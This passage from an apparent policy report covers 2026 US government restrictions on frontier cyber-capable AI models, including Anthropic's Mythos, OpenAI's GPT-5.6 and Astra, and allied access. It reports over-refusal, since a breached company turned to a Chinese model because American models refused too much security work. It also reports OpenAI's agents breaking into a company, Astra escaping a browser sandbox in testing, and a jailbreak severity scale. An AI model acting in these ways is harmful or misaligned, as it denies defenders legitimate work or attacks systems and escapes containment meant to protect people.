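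An annex to the letter named the approved organisations, which Anthropic said "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The State of AI reported that neither their foreign staff nor Anthropic's own non-citizen employees needed a licence any longer. This made the permission workable, since a large American software company can hardly run a security team if it has to exclude every foreign engineer. It also meant that the government was now choosing organisations rather than screening individual users by nationality.

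Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them.

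Glasswing members outside the United States did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the others did. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to restore access for the remaining domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed an export licence to supply them. From then on, the government influenced which partners got access without a formal legal requirement.

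With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed four measures:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher for ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials and a lab could still disagree about what score justifies a recall, but they would be discussing something more specific than whether a jailbreak exists.

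### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to give the model only to a few approved partners at first. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that strong.

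OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June opened the preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which sounds milder than seeking approval. Other customers had to wait, though none lost a model they already had.

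OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including security teams and partners abroad. It went along with the request because it thought complying was the quickest way to a broad release, and because the framework in the executive order did not exist yet. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model".

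OpenAI widened the preview globally shortly before the public launch on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* described the launch as permitted by the government. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an 8 July report on the end of the restrictions, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the executive order's ban on compulsory licensing.

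The official was legally right. But Lutnick had spoken to Altman two days before the preview, and a source told Axios that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI also knew that the same department had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, so refusing the request would have been risky. The request was not simply a threat made after that case, though, because OpenAI had already been working with the government on the release before it happened.

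Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the regime had no consistent rules. Their criticism applies most clearly to the list of names. A security company outside the first 20 could neither read the criteria nor appeal, while a competitor on the list started using the model up to 13 days earlier. A delay that short would do little harm to most companies, but the same procedure could cause a much longer one next time.

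### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Five Democratic U.S. senators took up these complaints on 3 August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked the administration to explain its legal authority, name the officials responsible and describe how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They supported action against real risks but wanted Congress to set the rules by statute.

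The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers and allies towards Chinese models. They cited the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, which used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too much of the work. This example is stronger evidence about labs' safeguards in general than about government controls, since the refusals may have been unrelated to government policy. In their letter, the senators suggested only that labs might be overcorrecting under government pressure.

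The administration was finishing its voluntary framework at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting then accepted the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public would not learn the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

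Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites sources who described parts of the framework. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limits on employees' access.

The framework excludes open models, which spares their developers a review but leaves out the models governments can control least after release. Officials can ask OpenAI to add a filter or cut off an account, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The framework would also not affect a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer published the weights three months later.

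The secrecy matters more than these technical limits to a company hoping to become a partner. Anthropic has since published its admission criteria, so a firm it rejects can at least see what evidence it lacks, while a firm missing from the government's list can't.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its next flagship model under its own rules. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

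OpenAI paused internal work with its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to the model's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Companies briefed on the new government framework still had basic questions, such as how long a review would take and who would carry it out.

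By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were public and may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which is better evidence of a real jump in ability.

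OpenAI then judged its new safeguards good enough for release. When it tested attempts to trick the models into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on filters outside the model, monitoring and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

Axios reported that Astra launched on 3 September, first for organisations in Daybreak. Paying customers got access within days. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue in the following weeks, but by the end of November, users needed Daybreak Red to get reduced refusals on Astra.

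OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention giving the government the first users' names, which it had done for GPT-5.6. Officials knew in advance about Astra's abilities and the delay, but OpenAI presented the delay and the choice of testers as its own decisions. The launch came four weeks after the August warning, about the length of the government's review period, though OpenAI attributed the time to its work on safeguards.

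### The government's part in Anthropic's highest tier

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not mention government review for the lower tiers.

There is a reasonable case for involving the government, because intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that a company could not find out. The review also affects few critical infrastructure operators, since most need only the lowest tier.

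Government involvement in the review is harder to defend when the applicant is foreign. If a European grid operator's red team needs Specialized Access to test its own equipment, the operator has to pass an Anthropic review that involves the US government. Its application would include the attack techniques it wants to use and proof of its authority over the grid, and it may not want American officials to see those details. Anthropic's description of the tier does not specify which agency takes part, what that agency sees or whether it can veto an applicant.

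### What partners outside the United States can get

By December 2026, organisations outside the United States could again use the public flagship models and apply for Mythos, although Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment.

Government teams can also apply for Red Team Access. They face much the same requirements as a bank's red team, but don't have to prove they have a wider security programme. The requirements don't limit applicants to American agencies, so an allied government could use this route without the joint review that applies to the highest tier. Anthropic's caution about organisations that mainly serve the military, police or intelligence services could still make access harder to get for some government teams.

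It is less certain whether NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have current Mythos models. They reportedly received access to Mythos Preview in June, but after the suspension newer Mythos models were reportedly limited to some American organisations until October. Existing Glasswing members were then due to move into the highest tier, which should give NATO and ENISA the current models if they are still members.

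Britain's access has been for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and has tested Mythos models for its published comparisons. This gives British officials early knowledge of what the models can do, but it doesn't by itself allow a British hospital or ministry to use them to search its own software for flaws.

The June suspension made some allies openly uneasy. The State of AI reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited it before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The five senators had warned that allies might question whether American systems would be "reliably available when needed".

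The allies have good reason to worry about reliability, because the suspension took effect within hours and gave customers no time to prepare. Vetting offers no protection, since the order cut off both vetted partners and ordinary subscribers. A foreign agency that builds its defences around Mythos therefore needs a fallback it controls. It could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines without American approval. But it would have to check the Chinese model for hidden weaknesses, and its staff would be using a model close to Anthropic's June flagship while approved American teams used Mythos 5.2.
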